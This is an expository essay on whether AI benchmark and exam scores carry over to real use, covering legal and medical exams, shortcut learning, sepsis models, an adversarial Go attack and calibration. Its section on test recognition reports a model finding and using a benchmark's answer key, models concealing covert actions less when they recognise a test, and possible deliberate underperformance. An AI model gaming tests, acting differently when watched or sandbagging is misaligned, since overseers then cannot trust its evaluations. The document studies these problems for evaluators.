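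A law graduate who does well on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions usually writes good essays too, so a person's score on one kind of question is some evidence of how they will do on another. The bar exam was one of the first tests from which people drew the same inference about language models.

*GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) found that GPT-3.5 did much better than guessing on the multiple-choice part but did not pass. A few months later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4 a score of 298 out of 400 on the whole exam, at about the 90th percentile of candidates. GPT-3.5's 213 put it at about the 10th. Martínez found that the 90th percentile matched charts from the February sitting in Illinois, when most candidates are people who failed in July. He worked out where the same score would fall in other groups:

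| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez estimated the last two rows by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. His abstract gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th for the whole exam among those who passed. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first scored GPT-4 reject his conclusion. But the February group is plainly the wrong one for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers.

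The gap between multiple choice and essays matters more for construct validity. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 scored well above the middle on multiple choice and near the bottom on essays. An employer who saw only the multiple-choice score and assumed the essay score would match, as it roughly does for people, would have been badly wrong. But the essay scores are doubtful, because the graders had no official marking guide or training in marking the bar exam, and at first they knew which essays came from GPT-4.

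*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) later found a similar gap in India. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the top human candidates on all four multiple-choice law exams. But on three written papers from an exam for advocates, all five graders gave its answers a lower total than the human answers, by 9 to 50 marks. The model did about as well as the humans on professional ethics but worse on leading cases, where four of the five graders scored it 12 to 18 marks lower.

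Models have since come close to the top of several professional exams. On a training exam for plastic surgeons, *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) reported a rise from the 3rd percentile of trainees to the 97th in one model generation. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reported that GPT-5 averaged 95.22% across the three parts of the US medical licensing exam. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reported the first documented perfect score by a language model on an official law school admission test. That test had been published, so the models may have seen it in training. But when Ku removed the models' reasoning before each answer, accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points, mostly on logical questions. This suggests that the models were doing more than recalling answers.

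Researchers often conclude too much from such scores. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* takes the 95.22% to demonstrate readiness for high-stakes clinical reasoning, but GPT-4o had already averaged 92.34% on the same questions, which by the same reasoning would make it nearly ready too. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for Zero-Shot Multimodal Medical Reasoning in Radiology and Radiation Oncology* (2025) reports that GPT-5 answered 136 of 150 questions correctly on a mock medical physics board exam, and suggests that it can work at or above the level of an entry-level physicist. That score of 90.7% has a margin of error of about 4.7 points, so GPT-5 clearly exceeded the usual pass mark of 70% to 75%. But the pass mark was set for people who must also complete supervised clinical training.

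Few benchmark developers collect the evidence needed to justify a broader claim. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed published language model benchmarks and found that 160 compared their results with other tests of similar abilities, while 294 did not. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself.

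### Borrowing the mathematics of human testing

Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits, has a precise version of the question whether a test works the same way in two groups. Write $X_i$ for the answer to question $i$, $\theta$ for the ability and $g$ for the group. A test has measurement invariance if

$$P(X_i \mid \theta, g) = P(X_i \mid \theta)$$

so that people and models with the same ability have the same chance of each answer. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that nobody should read a model's score on a human test as they would a person's until they have checked this.

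When researchers have checked whether personality tests measure the same traits in models as in people, a property called invariance, the tests have failed. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues, who gave a standard questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits that the questionnaire finds in people. A common measure of how consistent the answers are with one another could still look good, so a researcher using only that measure could have missed the problem. Personality questionnaires have no right answers, though, so their failure is only weak evidence against using exams.

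Item response theory bears on exams more directly. Its common two-parameter version gives the chance of a correct answer as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ measures how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Examiners estimate both from many candidates' answers. When $a$ is near zero, strong candidates do about as well on the question as weak ones, which can be a sign of a faulty answer key.

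A model's ability could go on the same scale as a person's if $a$ and $b$ transferred from people to models, but so far they transfer only in part. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can preserve much of the order in which people find questions hard, but that this varies widely by subject and test. On 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam, ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty. Larger models were not always closer to people than smaller ones. Pooling different models improves the results. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) cites work in which a varied group of models produced estimates that correlated highly with those from people. This correlation is useful for designing exams, but it does not show that any single model's score means what a person's would.

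Researchers can also fit the theory to models alone, which avoids the comparison with people but leaves few test-takers. A human exam may have thousands of candidates, while *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the number of distinct models at tens or hundreds. Running one model many times does not add candidates. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) fitted the theory to 17 models marking students' answers. Its estimates of the models' ability were very stable, but its estimates of difficulty were noisier.

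Some evidence suggests that abilities go together in models too. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compared six exam-style benchmarks and found rank correlations above 0.7 between all pairs, leaving out the benchmark that used questions from China's college entrance exam. At least for the models in that study, a high score on one written exam is therefore some evidence of how a model will do on others. We can't infer from it whether the same models can examine a patient or advise a client.

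### Naming the cases a score covers

One response is to specify exactly what each claim about a model covers. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight "competency coordinates" for medical AI. Five describe the work: the patient's condition, the phase of care, the setting, the task and the type of health worker whose reasoning the system supports. The other three describe the system's part in it: who it interacts with, which step of their reasoning it enters and how much authority it has. For example, the coordinates could describe a tool that helps a cardiologist take in information when counselling emergency patients with heart failure about treatment.

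A licensing exam score leaves most of these coordinates blank. A written question may specify a condition and a phase of care, but answering it doesn't involve questioning a patient or handing over to a nurse. The score also doesn't show whether a doctor should check the model's advice before acting on it. GPT-5's 95.22% is therefore evidence about how well it answers written medical questions, and using it in an emergency department would require evidence from that setting.

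Safavi-Naini and colleagues go further and claim that success at one set of coordinates provides minimal evidence about any other. Their coordinates come from lists of 1,918 conditions, 7 phases, 12 settings, 58 tasks and 86 types of health worker, which multiply to about 800 million combinations. Including the 84 ways the system can take part raises the total to about 67 billion. If each combination needed its own test, nobody could approve either a general medical model or a doctor.

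The size of the list does not prove the claim. There are 10,000 ways to multiply two whole numbers from 1 to 100, but a pupil who gets a few hundred random examples right can probably do the rest, because one method covers them all. How far a medical model's skills generalise in this way is an empirical question, and Safavi-Naini and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their framework on real systems.

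Testers can also sample across combinations instead of testing each one, as long as they state clearly what the result covers. If a model handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without an error, its average error rate across the whole population is probably below 1 in 1,000. But if only ten of those cases involved heart failure in an emergency department, its error rate on such cases could be as high as 26%.

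## Why a good score may not carry over to real use

The retinal model's accuracy fell by about eight points when Korot and colleagues moved it from UK Biobank to Moorfields, even though the UK Biobank test used a large sample of photographs the model had not seen. Drops like this have several possible causes, and each calls for a different check. The model may have relied on a feature that helps only in the test data, or the patients may differ from those in the test. Someone may be searching for the rare inputs on which a strong model fails. Users may get less out of the model than testers did. Some language models also behave differently when their input looks like a test.

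### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In 2020, several teams reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) showed that the teams had taken images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the film, therefore predicted the diagnosis. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it gives the right answer in the test data but not in the intended use.

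DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks using the same method. Their first dataset combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital with 408 positive ones from journal figures and websites. Their second, meant to be fairer, combined 96,270 negative X-rays from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, with 1,596 positive ones from the same region's hospital system. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The AUC was about 0.99 on new X-rays from the sources used in training, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset. Networks trained on either dataset therefore lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing.

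The team checked whether the gap arose only because the positive X-rays in journals showed more obvious disease. They relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, and the gap remained. The gap also appeared with simpler models.

Heat maps then suggested that the networks were using the lungs in some images, but also the image edges and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To test the letters directly, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the positive one, the network's odds that the patient had COVID-19 fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 79 to 1. This change was significantly larger than the change from swapping random patches of the same size. The network still favoured COVID-19, so the letters were only one of several influences.

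DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, because they could not separate real signs from shortcuts in the performance that remained at the new hospitals. Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, and this ability carried over well between the datasets. If men were infected more often in both places, a network could use sex to pass a test at a new hospital without learning much about lungs.

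The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, according to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked. Researchers have also found shortcuts in other specialties. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs and pen marks around suspicious moles. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that relies on drains detects cases that doctors have already diagnosed. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Because each network checks for only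 one kind of shortcut, a dataset that passes may still contain others that nobody thought to check for.

People take shortcuts too. A student can gain marks on a badly written multiple-choice exam by noticing that the longest option is usually right. An examiner can catch such shortcuts by asking a radiology student to point to the abnormality on the film, and a supervisor can watch the student read films from new patients. The networks had only images and labels to learn from, but a radiology student is unlikely to make the same mistake because any teacher would explain that the letters are not part of the patient.

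### The Epic Sepsis Model and its patients

Sepsis is a reaction to infection so severe that it damages the organs. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that uses a hospital's electronic records to calculate each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Its opacity was commercial, since an engineer could easily have understood the model if Epic had published the weights.

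Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not already received timely antibiotics, so the alerts could have helped few patients.

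Differences between patients may not fully explain the gap, because Epic and the University of Michigan team also measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, describes Epic's definition of sepsis in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated each one from the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well partly by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded alerts that came after the doctors had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was of little use to hospitals. Epic objected that the study had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model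 on, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Comparisons between hospitals give better evidence that the mix of patients affects how well a model performs. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in one network, where the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A hospital's patients also change over time. The university paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests the new mix of patients as a possible reason, but adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is overstretched.

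In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had tuned it this way. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. This time, the outside test broadly confirmed Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86.

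Most alerts were still false. Write $\pi$ for the share of patients who develop sepsis, $s$ for the share of those whom the model flags, and $c$ for the share of the other patients whom it correctly leaves alone. The chance that a flagged patient has sepsis is then

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

At Michigan, with the model set to catch 60% of cases, $c$ was 0.83 and $\pi$ was 0.041, so 13% of its alerts were right. If it had performed the same at MetroHealth, where $\pi$ was 0.018, only 6% would have been right. A change in how common a disease is can therefore halve the share of alerts that are right, even when the model performs the same. At MetroHealth, 20% of alerts were actually right, because the model flagged far fewer patients without sepsis there. Wong and colleagues think the model does better where more patients arrive with sepsis already developing.

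Two features of the 2026 study may make the model look better than it is. A case counted as sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture, so patients with untreated sepsis are not counted as misses. At Michigan, the study also left out 30% of the sepsis cases because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Even so, the second version is clearly better than the first, which more than 100 health care organisations were still using in August 2025.

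A doctor who moves from a village practice to a cancer centre faces the same problem, since a fever is more likely to be dangerous there. Each hospital guards against this by granting its own privileges. Wong and colleagues similarly recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, far better than any human. It learned largely by playing against itself, which ought to expose weaknesses because each copy gains by exploiting the other's mistakes.

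In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but had no access to the weights. It began by playing randomly against an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. To look ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It therefore learned to beat this one opponent rather than to play Go well.

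The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). It had used 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Many players would call that a technicality, so the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result. Then they trained a new attacker against the patched version.

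The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is stronger than the best humans. At ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of the time. The attacker lured KataGo into letting a large ring of its stones be surrounded and captured. Amateurs can easily beat the attacker, but human experts have learned its trick and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

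The Go program KataGo evaluates some positions wrongly, but they hardly ever come up unless an opponent steers the game towards them. Even if KataGo played 3,000 games against professionals without a loss, it could still lose every game to an opponent who did this each time.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three repairs: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the repaired program. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the same ring trap. A repair therefore needs testing against a new attacker, because success against the old one may show only that the program has learned to counter that attack.

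A weakness that only a determined attacker would find matters more in some uses than in others. It is a minor worry for a model that reads retinal photographs, because patients have no reason to tamper with them. It is a greater worry for spam filters and credit scoring, which some people try to fool, and for language models whose users try to get round their safeguards.

Human players also have weaknesses that rivals study before a match, but nobody can copy a professional and practise against the copy day and night. A professional who lost a big group this way would also watch for it in the next game, whereas the copy of KataGo did not learn from its losses. Tournaments catch ordinary weaknesses because the opponents are trying to win. Medicine has little like this, although prescription databases help catch patients who fake pain to get opioids from several doctors.

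### When the public asks the questions

A language model's score can mislead even when nobody attacks the model, if the testers wrote better questions than its users will. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), a study from Oxford, measured this for medical advice. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain and used ten medical scenarios. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do next, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

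The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a language model did no better than those who used other sources. Models tested alone received the full text of each scenario, while participants decided what to tell the model and often left out something important. Even when a model included the right condition among its suggestions, the participant could pick another. The team also used a language model to simulate patients as a cheaper substitute for people, but the results did not predict how real people would fare.

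The participants were imagining an illness, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. The size of the gap today is therefore uncertain. But a score like GPT-5's 95.22% on the medical licensing exam belongs in the first row of the table, and filling in the second row requires a trial with people because it can't be calculated from the first.

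Doctors can also fail in this way if they know medicine but do not ask the patient the right questions. Medical schools test for this by having students interview actors who play patients, and supervisors continue the test when trainees see real patients.

### Models that recognise a test

BrowseComp is a benchmark of difficult questions that a model must answer by searching the web. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had noticed how oddly specific the questions were, guessed that they came from BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. This differs from contamination because the model found the answers during the test rather than memorising them in training. It is an example of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

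Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose measuring what this recognition does to behaviour. Let $P_T$ be how often a model shows some behaviour when a task looks like a test, and $P_D$ how often it does so when the same task looks like ordinary use. The Evaluation Differential is

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

Suppose a model deceives its user in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in real use is below 10%. If recognising the test lowers deception by 20 percentage points, then $ED$ is −0.20, the real rate is 25% and the claim is false. On BrowseComp, $ED$ is probably positive, because recognising the benchmark raised the score.

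Averaging a model's results over both situations can hide a difference between them. A model that always shows the behaviour in tests and never in ordinary use averages 50% over an equal mixture of the two. So does a model that shows it half the time in both. $ED$ is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. An ordinary benchmark is even less informative than the average, because it usually contains only the test-like version.

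Vishwarupe and colleagues sort the available evidence into four layers:

| Layer | What the auditor examines | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural differential | Whether behaviour changes between test-like and ordinary settings | Black-box | Does not show why |
| Verbalised recognition | Whether the model writes that it may be in a test | Its output, and its written reasoning if available | Misses recognition that the model does not write down |
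| Latent recognition | Whether activations carry signs of recognising a test | White-box | The method for reading them may be wrong |
| Context-cue sensitivity | Which details of the task cause the change | Black-box | Costly, and can miss cues that act together |

They put behaviour first because safety claims are about what a model does, and because outsiders can measure it without the developer's help.

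Most published figures concern how often models recognise that they are being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the model wrote that it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. Anthropic also used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text, and found signs of recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test for destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to share them. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that models recognise tests far more often than they say so in writing. The figures probably support this, but the 9% and the 26% come from different tests. The comparison with real conversations is also loose, because coding problems differ from chat in many ways besides being tests.

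OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, have the best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. They trained models to take fewer covert actions, such as hiding something from the user. Covert actions became rarer in tests, but the models also reasoned more about being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed that reasoning and decreased when they introduced it, so at least part of the improvement depended on the models recognising the test. How much would remain in ordinary use is unknown, because suppressing the reasoning does not make a test the same as ordinary use.

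Behaviour can also depend on details unrelated to recognition, such as how a prompt is phrased. When the UK AI Security Institute scored sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it found a 24-point gap between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. A tester who used only one kind of prompt would have misjudged the level of sycophancy on the other.

A model that solves a task in a test can solve it under those conditions, even if it recognised the test. Test results are weaker evidence of how often the model will do something in ordinary use. A claim that some bad behaviour stays below a limit may be false even if the test result was well under that limit. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may also understate what the model can do, since it might underperform on purpose.

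Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that auditors estimate the difference by repeating the test in a form that resembles real use, then removing suspicious details one at a time. They have applied this scheme only to published reports and have not yet run it on a model. Its main difficulty is that a model may also recognise the disguised version as a test. The two results would then agree, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that testing made no difference. Human raters can check whether they can tell the two versions apart, but a model may notice cues that people miss.

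Human candidates nearly always know when they are taking an exam, so a careless doctor can take more care that day than usual. The carelessness shows up in evidence from ordinary working days, such as complaints and the patient deaths that Gray and colleagues counted. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the record of its real conversations. The developer usually holds that record, and Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that evaluation becomes "safety theatre" if regulators see only the test results.

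## Guarantees from statistics and mathematical proof

A doctor cannot tell from an accuracy of 86.5% which of the retinal model's answers to doubt, and no test set includes every photograph the model will be given. Statistical methods can attach a confidence, or a list of alternatives, to each answer. Mathematical proofs can cover every input in a defined region, including untested ones. Each guarantee holds only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

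### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure the mismatch, testers sort a model's $n$ answers into groups by stated confidence. If group $m$ has $n_m$ answers, with average confidence $\text{conf}_m$ and a share $\text{acc}_m$ of them right, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

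$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. The model's average confidence is 83.5% and it is right 75% of the time, so it is overconfident by 8.5 points on average. The ECE is larger because the model's underconfidence at 60% does not cancel its overconfidence elsewhere.

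A confidence score can have a low ECE and still be useless. A model can get an ECE of zero by always stating its overall accuracy (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). If the retinal model stated 86.5% confidence for every UK Biobank photograph, its ECE there would be zero, but the score would not help a doctor tell its good answers from its bad ones. On the diseased eyes at Moorfields, the same figure would be 17 percentage points too high.

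Many researchers therefore prefer the Brier score, the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

Language models tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from the law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia.

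To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the team asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chances came from American life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Models built to reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on this task, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

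This pattern could arise because confidence follows accuracy only loosely. If a model's confidence falls by less than its accuracy when questions get harder, it will be overconfident on the hard ones. Calibration measured on one mix of easy and hard questions may therefore not hold for another, even if the model and the subject stay the same.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 newer models 200 multiple-choice questions. The best Brier score was 0.103, which Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared, and the worst was 0.367, from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25%. But this alone does not prove that they were badly calibrated. A model that always stated 60% and was right 60% of the time would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24.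 No perfectly calibrated model can have an expected score above 0.25, however, so 0.367 does indicate real miscalibration.

A quarter of the questions were about facts meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The stronger models assigned their answers to these a 25% chance of being correct but were right far more often, which suggests that the wrong options were easier to rule out than the question writer intended.

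People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1977. One volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 on ConfidenceBench, close to the best models, but one person cannot represent people in general, let alone experts. Professional experience does not guarantee calibration. The financial advisers Kahneman studied remained confident in skill that their results did not show. Medical licensing examinations mark multiple-choice answers only as right or wrong, and candidates do not state how sure they are, so a licence is little evidence that a doctor's confidence should be trusted.

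A model that overstates its confidence may still hold better information internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' activations carry a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the one behind their stated confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence in two language models to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, and improved calibration by adjusting them. An outsider with only black-box access could not read the internal signal or adjust the components.

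### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction has a model list several possible answers, with the list long enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. It treats the model as a black box and works even if the model's own probabilities are wrong. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the method over several decades, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts.

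Suppose a hospital has a model that assigns probabilities to eye diseases, and wants lists that include the true diagnosis 90% of the time. It takes 99 patients whose diagnoses it knows and whom the developer did not use in training, then follows these steps:

1. For each patient, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly.
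2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. Suppose the model gives a patient a probability of 0.60 for glaucoma, 0.25 for diabetic eye disease and less than 0.15 for each of two other conditions. The list then contains glaucoma and diabetic eye disease. If the model had given glaucoma 0.97, the list would contain only glaucoma.

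The threshold is the 90th score because the new patient makes 100. If nothing distinguishes this patient from the other 99, the score for their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It falls at or below the threshold when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. In general, with $n$ calibration cases and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

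$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. If $C(X)$ is the list for a new patient and $Y$ is the true diagnosis, then

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from the same population satisfy this. UK Biobank volunteers and Moorfields patients are different populations, so a model calibrated on the volunteers would have no guarantee at the hospital.

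Even with exchangeable data, the 90% is an average over patients. Suppose 80% of patients have healthy eyes and their lists include the right answer 95% of the time, while the lists for the other 20%, who have diseased eyes, include it 70% of the time. The overall rate is still $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 90\%$. A hospital with enough cases can calibrate separately for diseased eyes, but it cannot do so for each individual patient. *A Gentle Introduction* cites proofs that no method can guarantee useful lists at the stated rate for every possible patient without further assumptions about the data.

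The 90% is also an average over the sets of calibration cases the hospital might have drawn. With 99 cases and no tied scores, about 6% of those sets give a threshold whose long-run rate is below 85%. More cases would reduce this variation.

A bad model can satisfy the guarantee by producing long lists. A model that listed every known eye disease would always include the right one but would be useless. The length of the lists therefore matters as much as the coverage rate, and neither measures whether the model chose its answers for sound reasons. Networks that detected COVID-19 from lettering on X-rays could have produced short lists with the promised coverage, as long as new patients came from the same sources.

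### Proving that nearby inputs get the same answer

Testing a model on 3,000 random cases without finding an error bounds only its average error rate. A mathematical proof about a network can cover every input in a region, but it requires access to the network's weights. Such a proof is about the network's own behaviour, unlike the machine-checked proofs of mathematical results that some models produce.

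The most common property to prove is local robustness. Take a photograph $x_0$ whose correct class is $c$, and allow every pixel to change by at most $\varepsilon$. The network $f$ is locally robust at $x_0$ if

$$f(x) = c \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \leq \varepsilon$$

If each pixel has 256 brightness levels, $\varepsilon$ might be one level, a change that nobody would notice. Researchers study this property because tiny, deliberately chosen changes can make a network misclassify a picture.

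The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a layer that computes $y = Wx + b$ from inputs between $l$ and $u$:

$$l_y = W^+ l + W^- u + b, \qquad u_y = W^+ u + W^- l + b$$

Here $W^+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones. The output is lowest when inputs with positive weights take their lowest values and inputs with negative weights take their highest.

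The interval method always gives a safe range for the output, but the range is often too wide. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6, two units $h_1$ and $h_2$ that both copy $x$, and the output $y = h_1 - h_2$, which is always 0. The method gives both units the range [0.4, 0.6], so the lowest output it allows is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ and the highest is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. It treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if they could vary separately, although they are always equal. The method would therefore fail to prove that $y$ never exceeds 0.1, even though the claim is true.

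These losses build up from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for part of the calculation in small networks that recognise handwritten digits, the lower bound moved by about 6 in a four-layer network and by 792 in a six-layer one. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family can overestimate ranges severely but work well in practice.

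Better tools track how each unit depends on the original input. In the example, they would represent $y$ as $x - x$ and get exactly 0. Real networks also contain units that turn negative totals into zero, a function that no single straight line can describe. The CROWN method encloses each of these units between two straight lines, so its bounds are tighter than interval bounds but usually not exact.

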